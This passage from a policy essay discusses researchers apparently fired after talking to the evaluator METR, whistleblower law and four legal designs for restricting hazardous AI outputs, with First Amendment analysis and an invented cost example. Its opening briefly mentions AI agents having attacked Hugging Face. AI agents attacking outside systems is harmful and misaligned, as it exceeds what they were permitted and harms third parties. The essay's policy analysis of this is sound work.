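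Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers wrote in their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. He believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The researchers also wrote that they feared how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

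Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can break a reasonable rule while trying to make a system safer, and a company can enforce that rule more readily against people who annoy it. Outsiders can't tell without knowing what the three shared and what the policies said. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish either, but it wrote the rule, investigated the breach and chose the penalty, so people who distrust it have no independent finding to rely on.

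California's SB 53 offers limited help in such cases. It protects certain safety employees who report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. That list does not include private evaluators such as METR, so an employee in the researchers' position who contacts one may lack the protection they would have if they called the attorney general. Nothing public suggests that the researchers' dispute depended on this law.

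Company policies tend to treat hazard and confidentiality as one question, and it would help to separate them. An outside expert could decide whether a disclosure contained hazardous content, and the company could then handle ordinary confidentiality as an employment matter. If an employee told an evaluator only how often a model gave a working method, the company might still object, but it could not honestly call the disclosure dangerous to the public.

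Government secrecy can also hide failures. When the Commerce Department's center stopped publishing its reports, readers lost one of the few sources on AI safety not written by AI developers. According to ABC News, some critics fear officials could mute the center's findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. Both could happen, but more money would benefit the public less if the center's results stayed secret.

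### Four designs and their costs

Of the four designs for closing the gap, only self-regulation exists in nearly complete form. Designation after notice would be the easiest compulsory design to defend in an American court.

Any compulsory system must account for the First Amendment. American courts have not settled whether a model's output is itself protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's words as protected speech at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death. But a person who publishes an output is speaking, and the Supreme Court wrote in 2011 that creating and sharing information is speech. A government that restricts text because of its subject usually has to show a compelling need and use the narrowest means available.

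To compare the costs, suppose a four-person university group tests biology models on a budget of $400,000 a year. The dollar figures that follow are invented.

**A born-hazardous statute** would list a few subjects, such as making a virus spread more easily, and restrict any AI output on them from the moment software creates it. Its great advantage is that the output would always be legally protected. Everyone who runs a test on these subjects would know their duties beforehand, and a thief who took an unread log would clearly have taken restricted material. The statute would also remove developers' temptation to leave a log unread, since they would have to store it safely whether or not they knew what it contained.

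The statute would also be the hardest option to defend in court, because it would burden speech that no one had yet judged. Testers who can't tell whether an output fits the description could also argue that the law is too vague. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated abuse images that involved no real child and were not obscene, so disgust or fear is not enough to justify a ban. The government's case would be stronger if the statute regulated only how people store the outputs and left publication to a separate decision. If approved storage, training and legal advice cost $80,000 a year, the university group would lose a fifth of its budget, while a company that spends $4 billion a year would hardly notice the expense. Public money for shared storage would remove much of that difference.

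**Designation after notice** would leave an output unrestricted until an agency designated it. The holder would then have to freeze it for perhaps 14 days, and the agency would have to persuade a judge to extend the freeze. This restricts far less text than a statute and gives the holder a hearing. But an agency can't designate a file it doesn't know exists, and the notice confirms that experts take the file seriously, as the lawsuit did with Morland's article.

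An order against a specific text is a classic prior restraint. However, in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a government may require approval before a film is shown if the censor goes to court quickly and carries the burden of proof, and any restraint before the ruling is brief. A 14-day freeze with those safeguards would have a reasonable chance of being upheld, though judges may be less tolerant of restraints on scientific speech than the Court was of restraints on films. Most small groups would pay nothing under this design. If our group had a 2% chance each year of a dispute that cost $100,000, its expected cost would be only $2,000 a year, but a dispute would take a quarter of its budget for that year. The government could pay the holder's legal costs, much as the Invention Secrecy Act provides partial relief by allowing a claim for damages.

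**Licensed custodians** would hold the most dangerous outputs under government rules. Developers would deposit files, and the custodians would decide who could use them. Keeping expertise and secure storage in one place means small groups don't have to build their own. It could also make companies less likely to lose evidence. To limit the custodians' power, the licence should require them to explain their decisions, meet deadlines and accept appeals.

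Voluntary deposit raises few First Amendment problems. A law that let only a custodian keep the file would create a licensing system for information, and courts would demand clear criteria and quick review. The government might also owe compensation if it took the only copy of something valuable. For the university group, depositing the file could be cheaper than storing it securely, but a six-week wait for its own data could use up much of a summer student's project.

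**Self-regulation** leaves decisions to developers, perhaps with shared standards and outside checks. It is fast, can change with the technology and lets a company act on a file whose danger no legislator foresaw. It works well for the parcel-locker engineer. But for outputs that could cause mass harm, it relies on the company whose reputation would suffer most if the file became public, and on its competitors following the same rules.

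Private companies can restrict their own files without violating the First Amendment, which limits only the government. But officials may not coerce private firms into punishing or suppressing speech on their behalf, as a unanimous Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). A developer that agreed to a "voluntary" restriction a few weeks after the Fable letter might have felt it had little choice. It would have to prove a threat in court, though, and few companies want to sue an agency that can take their product offline within hours.

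Self-regulation would spare small groups from writing reports and renting a vault, but the large developers would set the rules, including who may test their models and which results a tester may share. A developer whose terms of service ban attempts to produce dangerous answers can close the university group's account halfway through a study, and the group could appeal only to the company it was testing.
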